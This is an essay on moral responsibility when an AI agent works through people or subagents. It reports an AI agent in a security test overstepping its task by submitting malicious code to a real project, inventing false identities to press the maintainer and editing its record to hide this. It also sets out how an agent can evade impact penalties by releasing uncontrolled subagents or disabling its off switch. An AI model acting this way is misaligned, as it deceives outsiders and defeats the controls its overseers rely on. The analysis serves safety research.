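In 1981, the philosopher Alan Gewirth defended the principle that an earlier party is not morally responsible for a harm if someone else, knowing the circumstances, then produces it intentionally or recklessly. He gave the example of Martin Luther King, whose critics held him responsible for the violence that followed civil rights demonstrations. King could foresee that opponents would attack the demonstrators, but under Gewirth's principle he was not responsible for the attacks. Without some principle like this, anyone willing to react violently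 to a protest could make the protesters responsible for the violence.

In "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985), Michael Zimmerman disputed the idea that a later person's free act is enough to relieve an earlier person of responsibility. In another paper from that year, he argued that people who share responsibility for an outcome can each be fully responsible for it. If he is right, blaming the attackers in full doesn't settle whether King was also to blame. A better reason to think King wasn't is that he had a good cause and was entitled to demonstrate peacefully. An agent that picks a spiteful freelancer when a reliable one is available has no similar justification.

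I would still hesitate to treat the freelancer exactly like the disk.

We can monitor a disk constantly or throw it away, but doing the equivalent to people restricts them, which is how a clingy agent behaves.

Bernard Williams attacked the opposite extreme in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). He called it *negative responsibility*, the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. In his best-known example, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die, but Williams thought it misleading to say that Jim would then have killed them through the soldiers, because the deaths would come from the soldiers' project. Williams suspected that Jim should accept the offer anyway, but he objected that utilitarians make the answer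 look obvious by ignoring whose project the killing is.

Delegation differs from Jim's case because the soldiers had their plan before he arrived, whereas a freelancer who follows an agent's brief is carrying out the agent's plan. Williams's argument therefore supports not holding an agent responsible for every deletion it could have prevented, but it gives no reason to excuse deletions the agent commissioned.

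### Deceived, coerced and ignorant delegates

The second premise is false if the delegate doesn't understand what they are doing. In an 1840 English case, Catherine Michael wanted her baby dead. She gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael was guilty of murder, although she had expected the nurse to give the poison.

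The doctrine behind such convictions is *innocent agency*. Someone who commits a crime through a person who lacks the necessary knowledge or capacity is guilty as if they had done it themselves. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, has a similar rule for anyone who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the act. By the same reasoning, an agent that gets a freelancer to delete the archive by telling him it contains only temporary files has deleted it through him, much as it would have through a script.

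A delegate can also know only some of the facts. The freelancer may realize that the files belong to another team but think that the team has agreed to the deletion. He then knows what he is doing but not what makes it wrong, and it would be odd if that were enough to relieve the agent that misled him of responsibility. An agent could also split the job among three freelancers so that each task looks harmless, and none of them would have made an informed choice to destroy the archive.

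Under the doctrine of innocent agency, fault passes back only to someone who was already at fault, so if the agent had no reason to doubt a wrong label, nobody in the chain is at fault.

Coercion is harder to classify. A freelancer who deletes the archive because the agent has threatened to publish his private messages knows what he is doing and could refuse. How far the threat excuses him depends on how serious it is compared with the harm he does. English law doesn't accept even a threat of death as a defence to murder, so a court can convict both the coerced killer and the person who made the threat. The delegate's blame can therefore vary separately from the delegator's. The threat may lower the freelancer's blame, but the agent's blame wouldn't necessarily have been low without it.

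### An attempt to act through a software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get a harmful result through a person who didn't know its purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real public software project. The project's maintainer had to approve the code, so the agent created false identities to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

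AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

If the maintainer had approved the code, they would have been an innocent agent, because a choice that rests on false identities and disguised code isn't an informed one. This would be true even though the maintainer had the power to refuse, as the actual refusal shows, and even if a more careful reviewer would have noticed the problem. The AI agent also changed its approach when challenged, which suggests, by Kenton and colleagues' test of adaptation, that it was trying to influence the maintainer's decision.

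The agent might itself have been mistaken, since it referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although people who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid reason, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably served the model's drive to finish the task.

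When a person acts on a convenient belief formed in this way, we don't usually accept the belief as an excuse. So how much blame the agent deserves here should depend on what it ought to have believed given the evidence, not on what it did believe.

The same argument arises for AISI, which had given the agent its task. AISI had asked it to solve a challenge, and the agent chose harmful means that nobody had suggested. AISI nevertheless acknowledged that it had left internet access open, had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task's intended scope. These failures resemble the decorator's failure to lock the door, because the missing precautions are meant to guard against just this sort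 of behaviour.

### Whether an AI delegate chooses freely

Hart and Honoré counted an act as less than voluntary if something had interfered with the choice, such as a threat, a mistake, a lack of capacity or a duty to act. They weren't concerned with whether human beings have free will. An AI system trained to follow instructions has something in common with a person under a duty. A manager who writes a letter is still responsible for it when a clerk posts it because that is the clerk's job.

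If AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise, as Porter and colleagues assume, the second premise is false for every AI delegate. Handing a task to a copy would then never relieve anyone of responsibility. But the first agent couldn't have chosen otherwise either, so any blame would fall on the people who built and operated the system.

It is hard to find a case in which an AI delegate's obedience to a harmful brief relieves the delegator of responsibility. Suppose two AI delegates each carry out 95% of harmless instructions, but one also carries out 95% of harmful ones and the other only 5%. The first delegate's agreement involves no judgement about the harm, so sending it a harmful brief is like running a script that fails one time in twenty. The second delegate's agreement seems more significant because it is selective, but it may well have complied because the brief hid the harm, which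 would make it an innocent agent. If it did understand the harm, it is more like the hired killer, whose free choice doesn't relieve the customer of responsibility.

The follow-up study contains some evidence on what a model's choices depend on. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model was using. Each piece stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the target. With about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample.

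When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. The model therefore responded much more to a prohibition than to evidence that somebody would get hurt. Five other models also attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This mismatch between the models' answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the mismatch in just three models.

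Hart and Honoré's premise holds only if the delegate's knowledge could have stopped the act. If a model can describe the harm when asked, but this makes no difference to what it does, it is informed only in a weak sense. These tests used hacking challenges in which the model chose the harmful means itself, so they don't directly measure how it would respond to harmful instructions from another agent.

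Models also differ widely in how often they try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 0 to 8%.

Two of those six, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never tried to deliver the code. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, as Mythos 5 did when it held back, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Only Opus 5.5's reasoning looks like the kind of judgement that could make a delegate's choice its own. Even that is uncertain, because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that the challenge was an alignment test, and they might behave differently when they don't suspect one.

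### How people judge chains of choices

Hart and Honoré presented their principle partly as a description of common sense, so experiments on ordinary judgement bear on it. Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues reported in "Causal superseding" (2015) that people call one party less of a cause when another party, whose contribution was also necessary, has broken a norm. The effect also appears outside morality. In one experiment, a player needed both a certain dice total and heads on a coin to win a game, and participants rated the coin as less of a cause when the needed dice total was very unlikely.

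By this pattern, an agent would seem less of a cause if its freelancer behaved badly than if he behaved normally, even though the agent did the same thing in both cases. That may be reasonable if the bad behaviour came as a surprise, but not if the agent chose him because he was unscrupulous.

Other experiments involve delegates who aren't fully free. In a story by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw (2015), workers attack a village after their government has influenced them. Participants blamed the workers less if the government had meant to bring about the attack than if its influence was unintentional, even though the workers did the same thing in both versions.

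Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested which features of manipulation have this effect. They ran seven experiments using six stories in which one party's act leads to another's and then to a death. In one story, a tourist drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks a table into a man, who dies. In other versions, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, or a dog knocks the table. In the first experiment, 480 participants rated how far each party was responsible, was to blame, and acted of its own free will.

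*Bypassing*, or producing an act without going through the person's own reasoning and desires, reduced the second party's responsibility most. The drug does this, unlike an ordinary instruction. Deceiving a freelancer falls between the two, because he still reasons for himself but from false information.

One could argue that training an AI system to comply is a kind of bypassing, since it gives the system its dispositions without asking for its agreement. If so, that is a reason to hold the developer responsible for what the system does. It is a much weaker reason to hold an agent responsible if the agent only sends the system a brief, because that agent didn't create the disposition to comply. The agent would be more responsible if it had chosen the system for its obedience.

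The most direct evidence about AI comes from a study by Carro and Lagnado, in which participants rated both cause and blame in stories about hacked bank accounts. The table gives rounded averages for four versions of the story. Just over 50 participants rated each version in which a person instructed an AI, and about 80 rated each version in which an AI instructed a person.

| Instruction | Who instructed whom | Instructor's cause / blame | Executor's cause / blame |
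|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking | Person instructed AI | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 |
| Make money by hacking | AI instructed person | 57 / 57 | 83 / 87 |
| Make money | Person instructed AI | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 |
| Make money | AI instructed person | 25 / 26 | 92 / 94 |

The AI that told a person to hack scored 57 for both cause and blame. It should have scored close to zero if a free and informed act ended the responsibility of everyone who acted earlier. The person's choice seems to have lowered the AI's rating without eliminating it. The rating was much lower when the AI had asked only for money and the person chose the crime, which fits the difference between hiring someone to kill and hiring someone who then decides to kill.

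When a person ordered an AI to hack, participants treated the AI a little like an innocent agent, in that they blamed it far less than the person. But they still gave it a blame score of 47, which is high for a mere instrument. Carro and Lagnado think perceived autonomy explains the pattern. Their design can't confirm this, because swapping the roles changed both the instructor and the executor. The AI instructor may have scored 57, compared with 82 for the human instructor, because it was an AI or because the human it instructed could have refused.

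Adding parties also changed the ratings. When the experimenters split the AI into a planner and a software tool, ratings of a user who had asked only for money fell from 51 to 25 for cause and from 50 to 28 for blame, even though the user's conduct was the same. Splitting the AI made little difference when the user had ordered the hack. Each new version had 80 participants.

Another pair of stories, each rated by about 80 participants, added the company that had developed the AI. In one, the company had skipped a security test, and participants rated it about as much a cause as the AI that decided to hack. The company's presence lowered the user's rating but hardly affected the AI's. So participants still treated the developer as a cause despite the AI's later decision. However, they were rating stories rather than deciding real cases.

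### Direct and facilitated harm in Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to describe and train the character of its Claude models, includes a version of this distinction. It says that direct harms are generally worse than "facilitated harms that occur via the free actions of a third party". It also holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does on its own initiative than for things someone has told it to do.

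They illustrate both comparisons with human examples. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. They add that all four may have behaved wrongly in some sense. So the burglar's free choice makes the teacher's conduct less bad but doesn't clear the teacher. This position is easier to defend than the first premise.

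The same document lists factors that affect how much weight Claude should give to a possible harm. One is whether Claude would be the *proximate cause*, meaning that it would cause the harm directly rather than help a person who does. Another is how responsible Claude would be, which could depend, for example, on whether someone had deceived it. Both factors appeared unchanged in the version on Anthropic's website at the end of May 2026.

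The burglary is the pupil's own project, not a task the locksmith delegated, just as the shooting was the soldiers' own project in Williams's example. If Claude decided on its own to hire a freelancer to delete an archive, the harm would come through a third party, which counts as less bad, but nobody would have told Claude to arrange it, which counts as worse. The reason for being lenient with the locksmith wouldn't apply, because the plan would be Claude's. It would make sense to reserve that leniency for cases where third parties know what they are doing and are pursuing their own plans.

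Other parts of the constitution already rule out some ways of working through people. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should basically never deceive anyone it interacts with, and should not influence people by means that bypass their rational agency. An agent that followed these rules could not have used false identities to win over a maintainer, however much weight it gave to the maintainer's choice. The constitution also says that Claude should be able to refuse instructions, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and that accepting human oversight doesn't mean "blind obedience".

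The constitution's *hard constraints*, a short list of things Claude must never do, reflect Williams's rejection of negative responsibility. They restrict what Claude itself does and don't require it to prevent others from doing the same. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but the constraint doesn't require it to stop one. Claude can therefore always satisfy every hard constraint by refusing. Anthropic accepts that restricting only Claude's own actions has unattractive results in some cases, in return for predictability.

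Several of the constraints also forbid serious help to other people, so a recipient's free choice to use a weapon does not excuse Claude for helping to make it. But a rule about what Claude "itself" does still has to define what counts as part of Claude. If Claude starts a subagent and the subagent performs a forbidden action, the rule covers that action directly only if the subagent counts as part of Claude. Otherwise, the rule has to cover Claude's starting or instructing the subagent.

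## Why a fixed boundary rewards delegation

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong showed in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that an agent can escape the attainable-utility penalty by building a subagent. The penalty measures only the original agent's abilities and treats the subagent as part of the environment. Supporters of the penalty had hoped it would leave an agent nothing to gain by working through others.

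### The attainable-utility penalty

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses the problem that designers often specify rewards wrongly. They can correct the reward later, but that doesn't help if the agent has already wrecked a factory's equipment. Because nobody knows in advance what the correct reward will be, the paper proposes that an agent should keep its ability to pursue many different goals roughly constant. If it can still do almost everything it could do before, it can probably still do what its designers really wanted.

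The designer supplies a list of side goals, which the agent never has to pursue. For side goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and from then on did all it could to achieve goal i. Later rewards count for less, because we multiply them by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing for one step. The penalty for an action is

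Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward is

task reward − λ × penalty / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ sets how strict the penalty is. Dividing by the last sum turns the penalty into a fraction of what the agent could have achieved anyway, so multiplying all the side rewards by a thousand changes nothing.

Random side goals worked surprisingly well in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to get past a crate without the side effect of pushing it into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random goals but found that five were enough. They think this works because abilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, a stuck crate interferes with many goals, including ones nobody thought to list.

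The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. For example, an agent that expects its designers to switch it off could hide somewhere in the factory and achieve far more than it could have after being switched off. If only losses counted, the agent would incur no penalty for hiding. Counting gains makes the penalty a limit on power, and subagents undermine that limit.

The baseline can be a world in which the agent never acted (the *inaction baseline*) or one in which it skipped only its latest action (the *stepwise inaction baseline*). Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise version, partly because under it an agent that does nothing never incurs a penalty.

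A single side goal is enough to show the difference. Suppose a red button is worth 1 the first time any robot steps on it, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent eight steps away has an attainable utility of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. At three steps, it has 0.9³, or about 0.73. For simplicity, we set the scaling aside and compare the two states directly, as Krakovna and colleagues do in their version of the measure. The agent's penalty for approaching the button is then 0.73 − 0.43 = 0.30.

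Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized by this amount once. Its first step towards the button raises its attainable utility from 0.43 to 0.48, which adds a penalty of 0.05, and the penalties for all five steps add up to 0.30. If it then stands still, it gets no further penalty. The inaction baseline keeps comparing it with an agent that never left its starting square, so its penalties total 0.83 by the end of the fifth step, and it gets another 0.30 for every further step it stays there.

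The stepwise baseline can also make a large gain in power look small. Suppose the designers will switch an agent off after two steps unless it disables its off switch, and the only side goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Doing nothing for one step is worth 9, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1. It would have been 10 if the baseline were being switched off. In a grid world of this kind, the simplest version of Turner and colleagues' agent did disable its switch. They addressed this by simulating several idle steps after both the action and doing nothing, then comparing the results.

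The penalty is too low because each attainable utility is calculated as if the agent will next drop its task and pursue the side goal.

### A second robot in the corridor

Armstrong's grid world contains the red button and a blue one. The agent gets its task reward as soon as any robot steps on the blue button. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, while a longer route stays at least eight steps from the red button. The agent starts eight steps from the red button, next to three parts that it can assemble into a second robot.

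The first case uses the inaction baseline and penalizes only gains. If the penalty is strict enough and the agent works alone, it takes the long corridor, as its designers would want. But it can also assemble the second robot, stay where it is, and let the second robot take the short corridor. The second robot can then get within three steps of the red button. The penalty, however, depends on how soon the original agent could get the red button pressed if it tried. The original agent is still eight steps away, so its attainable utility is still 0.43 and the penalty is zero.

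The formula calculates what the first robot would achieve if it changed its aim, but takes the second robot's behaviour as given. The designer drew the boundary around the first robot before the second existed, and the formula has no step for redrawing it.

The inaction baseline still constrains Armstrong's subagent. The side goal is achieved no matter which robot presses the red button, so if the subagent were on its way to press it, the original agent could achieve the side goal just by waiting. The original agent's attainable utility would rise as the subagent got closer, and it would be penalized for that increase. The subagent therefore has to leave the red button alone. Armstrong describes this as replacing a limit on what the agent can do with a weaker limit on what actually happens.

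Another of his posts, *Appendix* (2020), shows how much weaker that can be. In its grid world, an agent can reach the red button only by teleporting, and it permanently gains that power by stepping onto one of the glowing squares along a corridor. The penalty is meant to stop the agent from becoming that powerful. The agent starts two moves from a glowing square. With a discount factor of 0.9, its attainable utility is 0.9³, or 0.73, because it needs two moves and a jump to reach the button. Moving one step closer would raise this to 0.81. If the penalty is strict, the agent zigzags along the whole corridor, staying exactly two moves from the nearest glowing square.

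If the agent builds a subagent instead, the subagent steps onto a glowing square and teleports to the blue button. Nobody has touched the red button, and the original agent has become no more powerful. But the subagent can now teleport anywhere, which is the kind of power the designers wanted to keep any robot from having.

On the shared server, the side goal could be deleting archives. An agent that gave itself administrator rights would become much better at this and would incur a penalty. If it instead gave those rights to a copy it could not direct, its own ability to delete archives would stay the same. The penalty would be zero as long as the copy deleted nothing, even though the copy could now delete everything on the server.

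The stepwise baseline does even worse. Once the subagent is running, the original agent can stay idle for the rest of the episode. The actual state then always matches the baseline state, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does, even if it presses the red button. Turner and colleagues saw it as an advantage that idleness carries no penalty, but here it means that the agent can be penalized only for the steps that lead up to the subagent's release.

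### Escaping by giving up control

The result under the inaction baseline holds only if the agent cannot command the subagent. Suppose the subagent is three steps from the red button and would obey if the agent shouted "go south". The agent could then get the button pressed in three steps, so its attainable utility is 0.73 and its penalty is 0.30, the same as if it had walked to the subagent's position itself. The calculation therefore includes what the agent can do through a subagent it fully controls.

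The table compares the cases at the moment one of the robots is three steps from the red button. It leaves out what it takes to build the subagent.

| Robot near the red button | Original agent's attainable utility | Penalty per step, inaction baseline | Penalty, stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.30 in total for the approach |
| A subagent it can command | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0 while the agent does nothing |
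| A subagent it cannot command | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |

So under the inaction baseline, the agent escapes the penalty by giving up control. If an agent has to start a copy of itself on a company's server, the operator would much rather have a copy that somebody can still stop or give new instructions. But a penalty on the agent's own power applies to that kind of copy and not to a runaway one.

Penalties for losing ability are harder to evade through a subagent than penalties for gaining it. Suppose the agent can build a walking subagent only by giving up its own legs. If the subagent is independent, the agent can no longer get the red button pressed, so its attainable utility falls from 0.43 to 0 and it incurs the penalty. The agent can avoid the penalty by keeping control of the subagent, but then it hasn't really lost the ability. Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger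 than the penalty allows, but not weaker.

This matters for the choice between measures. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, averages how much harder it has become for the agent to reach each possible state of the world, ignoring states that have become easier to reach. It is meant to keep an agent from closing off options, as when it breaks a vase, and Armstrong thinks it still does this when the agent has subagents. Attainable utility is also meant to keep an agent from gaining power, and he thinks subagents largely defeat that purpose.

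Turner and colleagues penalize both increases and decreases in attainable utility, so an agent that wants to avoid the penalty needs enough control over the subagent to keep its own attainable utility from falling, but not enough to make it rise. Armstrong compares this to a penalty on the amount of cash he carries. He could keep the amount low by spending whatever he had, and keep a bank card so that he could always get more. With many side goals, an agent might not be able to meet this condition for all of them. But it only has to find a plan with a subagent that incurs a smaller penalty than doing the work itself.

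### Boulders and self-imposed limits

We could try to repair the penalty by adding the subagent's attainable utility to the agent's. This requires asking what the subagent would achieve if it headed for the red button. Armstrong replies that the agent might have built something too simple for the question to make sense. For example, the subagent could be a boulder that rolls down the corridor to the blue button because the agent pushed it toward it.

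It would be silly to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to go south, because its momentum determines its path. But a subagent's program determines its path in the same way, and the model that the penalty uses treats both as parts of the environment, without marking which of them has abilities worth counting. Kenton and colleagues' test of adaptation would distinguish a flexible subagent from a boulder, but not a subagent that follows a fixed route, which is all this escape requires.

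If the penalty counted the abilities of everything in the environment, there would be no need to distinguish subagents from boulders, but people's abilities would count too. An agent penalized whenever a person became more capable would have a reason to hold people back, so the problem of clinginess would return.

Readers of Armstrong's post disagreed about what it implies. One compared the problem to two parents whose son walks around and breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on the boy's age and much else, and people have developed complicated rules for such cases. This reader expected that a robust impact measure would also have to be complicated and use facts about the particular environment. Another replied that responsibility is a distraction and that simple measures already work in complex environments. The reply may be right about agents that can't build anything. But once an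 agent can move an ability across its own boundary, someone has to decide whether the ability still counts as the agent's. That is a question about responsibility, even if the answer is an equation.

Armstrong's most general point is that the agent doesn't need a subagent. Attainable utility depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by limiting its own future options. Suppose the agent can block itself from turning while it walks. It can then take the short corridor past the red button without raising its attainable utility for that button, because it can no longer turn towards it.

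Sometimes that would be acceptable. If the only danger were that the agent might press the red button, an agent that can't turn would be safe. But side goals are usually stand-ins for power in general. An agent on the server could permanently block its own use of the delete command and then collect access rights to every team's folders. It would be no better at deleting archives than before, but it could overwrite them, copy them or change who can read them. A long and varied list of side goals would catch some of this, but in principle the agent could block whichever abilities were on the list and keep the rest.

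A fixed boundary therefore fails in two ways. The agent can move its power outside the boundary, or keep it inside in a form the measure doesn't detect. The first way, delegation, is probably more practical, since today's agents can already start subagents but can't easily modify themselves.

### Krakovna's reply

Victoria Krakovna defended the stepwise baseline against Armstrong's example. She considered only the version that simulates events further into the future, because the simplest version misses delayed effects even when there are no subagents. After the agent builds a subagent, the longer simulation includes whatever the subagent goes on to do. The agent is therefore penalized when it builds the subagent, unless the subagent would achieve none of the side goals.

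Krakovna also suggested that a designer could choose side goals that any subagent would trigger. One example is a goal that gives reward in every state except the one the world was in before the subagent existed. If the agent does nothing and nothing else changes the world, the world stays in that state. If the agent builds a subagent that then does anything, the world leaves that state, so building the subagent incurs a penalty.

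Armstrong gave two answers in comments on his post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020). One was that this requires the designer to define a subagent, which he suspects nobody can do in general. Krakovna replied convincingly that the designer only has to recognize the starting state.

His other answer is harder to rebut. To deter the agent from building a subagent, the penalty for doing so must be larger than the penalty for the alternatives. Almost everything useful has some impact, so designers will set the strictness low enough for the agent to do something useful. Building a subagent might have a lower measured impact than any other useful plan, because the subagent can make fine adjustments that keep the penalty down and the original agent incurs no penalty once it stops acting. Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters, but her proposed side goal doesn't help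 much with it, since nearly any lasting change to the world would trigger that goal too.

Making the penalty stricter is a poor remedy on its own because it increases the advantage of delegating. As a hypothetical example, suppose a task is worth 1, doing it directly has a penalty of 0.3, and building a subagent to do it has a penalty of 0.05. If the penalty's weight, λ, is 1, the direct plan is worth 0.7 and the subagent plan 0.95. If the designer raises λ to 4, the direct plan is worth −0.2 and the subagent plan 0.8. For any λ between about 3.3 and 20, the agent will do the task only by delegating it. Above 20, it does nothing.

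Krakovna also conceded that building a subagent amounts to switching from the stepwise baseline to the inaction baseline for the rest of the episode. This can benefit even an agent with no dangerous plans. For example, when an agent driving a car along a winding road turns the wheel, the simulation compares turning with doing nothing, which ends in a crash. The agent is penalized at every bend for the large difference it makes by staying on the road. It can avoid these repeated penalties by building a subagent to drive and then sitting idle. Krakovna regards this as a general fault in the simulations that researchers need to fix.

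Armstrong accepted that simulating further ahead brings back some restrictions, but only those that apply under the inaction baseline. In the teleporting example, the subagent can't press the red button, but it can still learn to teleport. So Krakovna's reply works for harm that the simulation predicts and the side goals measure, but it doesn't restore the limit on power, which was there to protect against harm nobody had predicted.

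It is unclear how likely a real agent is to find such an escape, because Armstrong offers constructed examples and a mathematical argument, not a trained agent that discovered the gap. *In theory* (2020) gives the general argument, which assumes that the agent can build the subagent in a single action. Under this and some further assumptions about how the subagent responds to the agent, having a subagent adds nothing to the penalty. But real construction takes many steps, any of which might change some attainable utility. Armstrong acknowledges that this is the part of his argument most open to criticism. He points out that nobody has proved it impossible to build a subagent without penalty, and he assumes that a very intelligent agent could find a way.

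Supporters of the penalty later proposed dropping the side goals and measuring how well the agent could achieve its main goal. An agent usually wants power to achieve that goal, so it would be hard to gain useful power without affecting this measure. Armstrong objected that an agent could still escape the penalty by going idle once it had a subagent. Others complained that the new version no longer addresses side effects, since breaking a vase may not affect the agent's main goal.

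### Recent work on the penalty

The penalty still has descendants. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted it for agents built on language models. The agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default. A panel of weaker models, the overseers, scores each one, and the penalty for an action is

Σᵢ |score of the action − score of the default|,

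added up over all the overseers. The system picks the action with the best balance of usefulness and penalty. It becomes stricter after every harmful outcome and slightly more lenient after every harmless one, so that the rate of harm settles near a target.

The researchers tested this on 300 real programming problems. The agent wrote three patches for each problem, and half the time it was secretly told to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. When the system always chose the most thorough patch, 55% of its choices contained a planted flaw. With a target of 5%, the rate was 5.0%, but the share of problems solved fell from 29% to 14.3%, only a little above the 12% solved by the most cautious patches.

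This removes the fault that Armstrong found. The scores no longer depend on what the original agent could do if it changed its aim, so an overseer can object to an action that starts a subagent with administrator rights. But the overseers score only the actions that the main agent proposes, so nobody scores the subagent's actions unless someone sends them to the same panel.

Overman and Bayati's proof that the rate of harm will stay near the target also has a problem, because it assumes that the default action never causes harm. If the default is to do nothing and a subagent is already running, the agent can choose the default while the subagent deletes an archive. They mention that finding a safe default can be hard, but they don't list subagents or delegation among the limitations. Their method improves on the original penalty in other ways but doesn't solve this problem.

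*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) combines an attainable-utility term, measured against the stepwise baseline, with several other values. It includes an explicit action for starting a new agent and stipulates that each subagent inherits its parent's values. This assumption excludes Armstrong's kind of subagent without changing the penalty itself.

### Whether people use the same gap

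Armstrong's agents delegate because a formula rewards it. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people also delegate when doing so reduces the personal downsides of selfish or dishonest behaviour.

In 2010, John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber reported three experiments in which some participants, the principals, repeatedly shared money with a recipient. They either decided how much to give or hired another participant to decide for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that principals tended to choose the delegates who would give the least. Recipients received less when delegates made the decisions, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals could get an unfair split without ordering one, by continuing to hire delegates who gave little.

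In an experiment in Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher's "Shifting the Blame" (2012), one participant in a group of four could give everyone 5 points or choose an unfair split that gave 9 points each to the participant and a potential delegate and 1 point each to two recipients. The participant could also leave the choice to the delegate. Afterwards, a recipient could pay to take points away from the others. When the delegate chose the unfair split, recipients mainly punished the delegate and largely spared the participant who had delegated. Bartling and Fischbacher concluded that people can shift responsibility by delegating, and that this is a strong motive for doing it.

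Of the human experiments, this one most closely resembles an impact penalty. The recipients penalized whoever made the final choice, so participants let someone else make it. Participants could also guess what the delegate would do, since the delegate gained 4 points from the unfair split.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, replaced the human delegate with a machine. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to tell a machine how to report them:

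- They wrote rules, stating which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- They chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from, which were honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest.
- They set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. This fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. The order was the same when the researchers compared the average number reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. Köbis and colleagues explain the decline by how morally uncomfortable it is to cheat in each case. People can hardly avoid seeing the lie when they write "if I roll a 2, report a 6", but they can turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to the machine.

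The second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. The researchers expected the vaguer methods to attract more people, but about half delegated whichever method they were offered. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as participants in the first study. So the vaguer methods changed what people asked for but didn't make them more likely to delegate. This is weaker evidence than Bartling and Fischbacher's result that people seek out a gap in responsibility, perhaps because nobody could punish participants in the die-rolling task, so they had less reason to delegate.

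In the third study, 390 principals wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human delegate and for a machine. The principals described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people. The principals seem to have cared less about whether the delegate was human than about whether they had to spell out the lie.

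People and machines responded very differently once they were given instructions to cheat. The researchers recruited 975 people as delegates and paid them more if they complied. When the instructions called for full cheating, many refused and reported honestly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases, and Llama 3.3 in 79%. These models are old, and newer ones may well behave differently. Adding a warning to the instructions reduced cheating. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the principal's message, worked best, while a general reminder about fairness and integrity had less effect. A fourth study, about tax evasion, again found a gap between people and machines.

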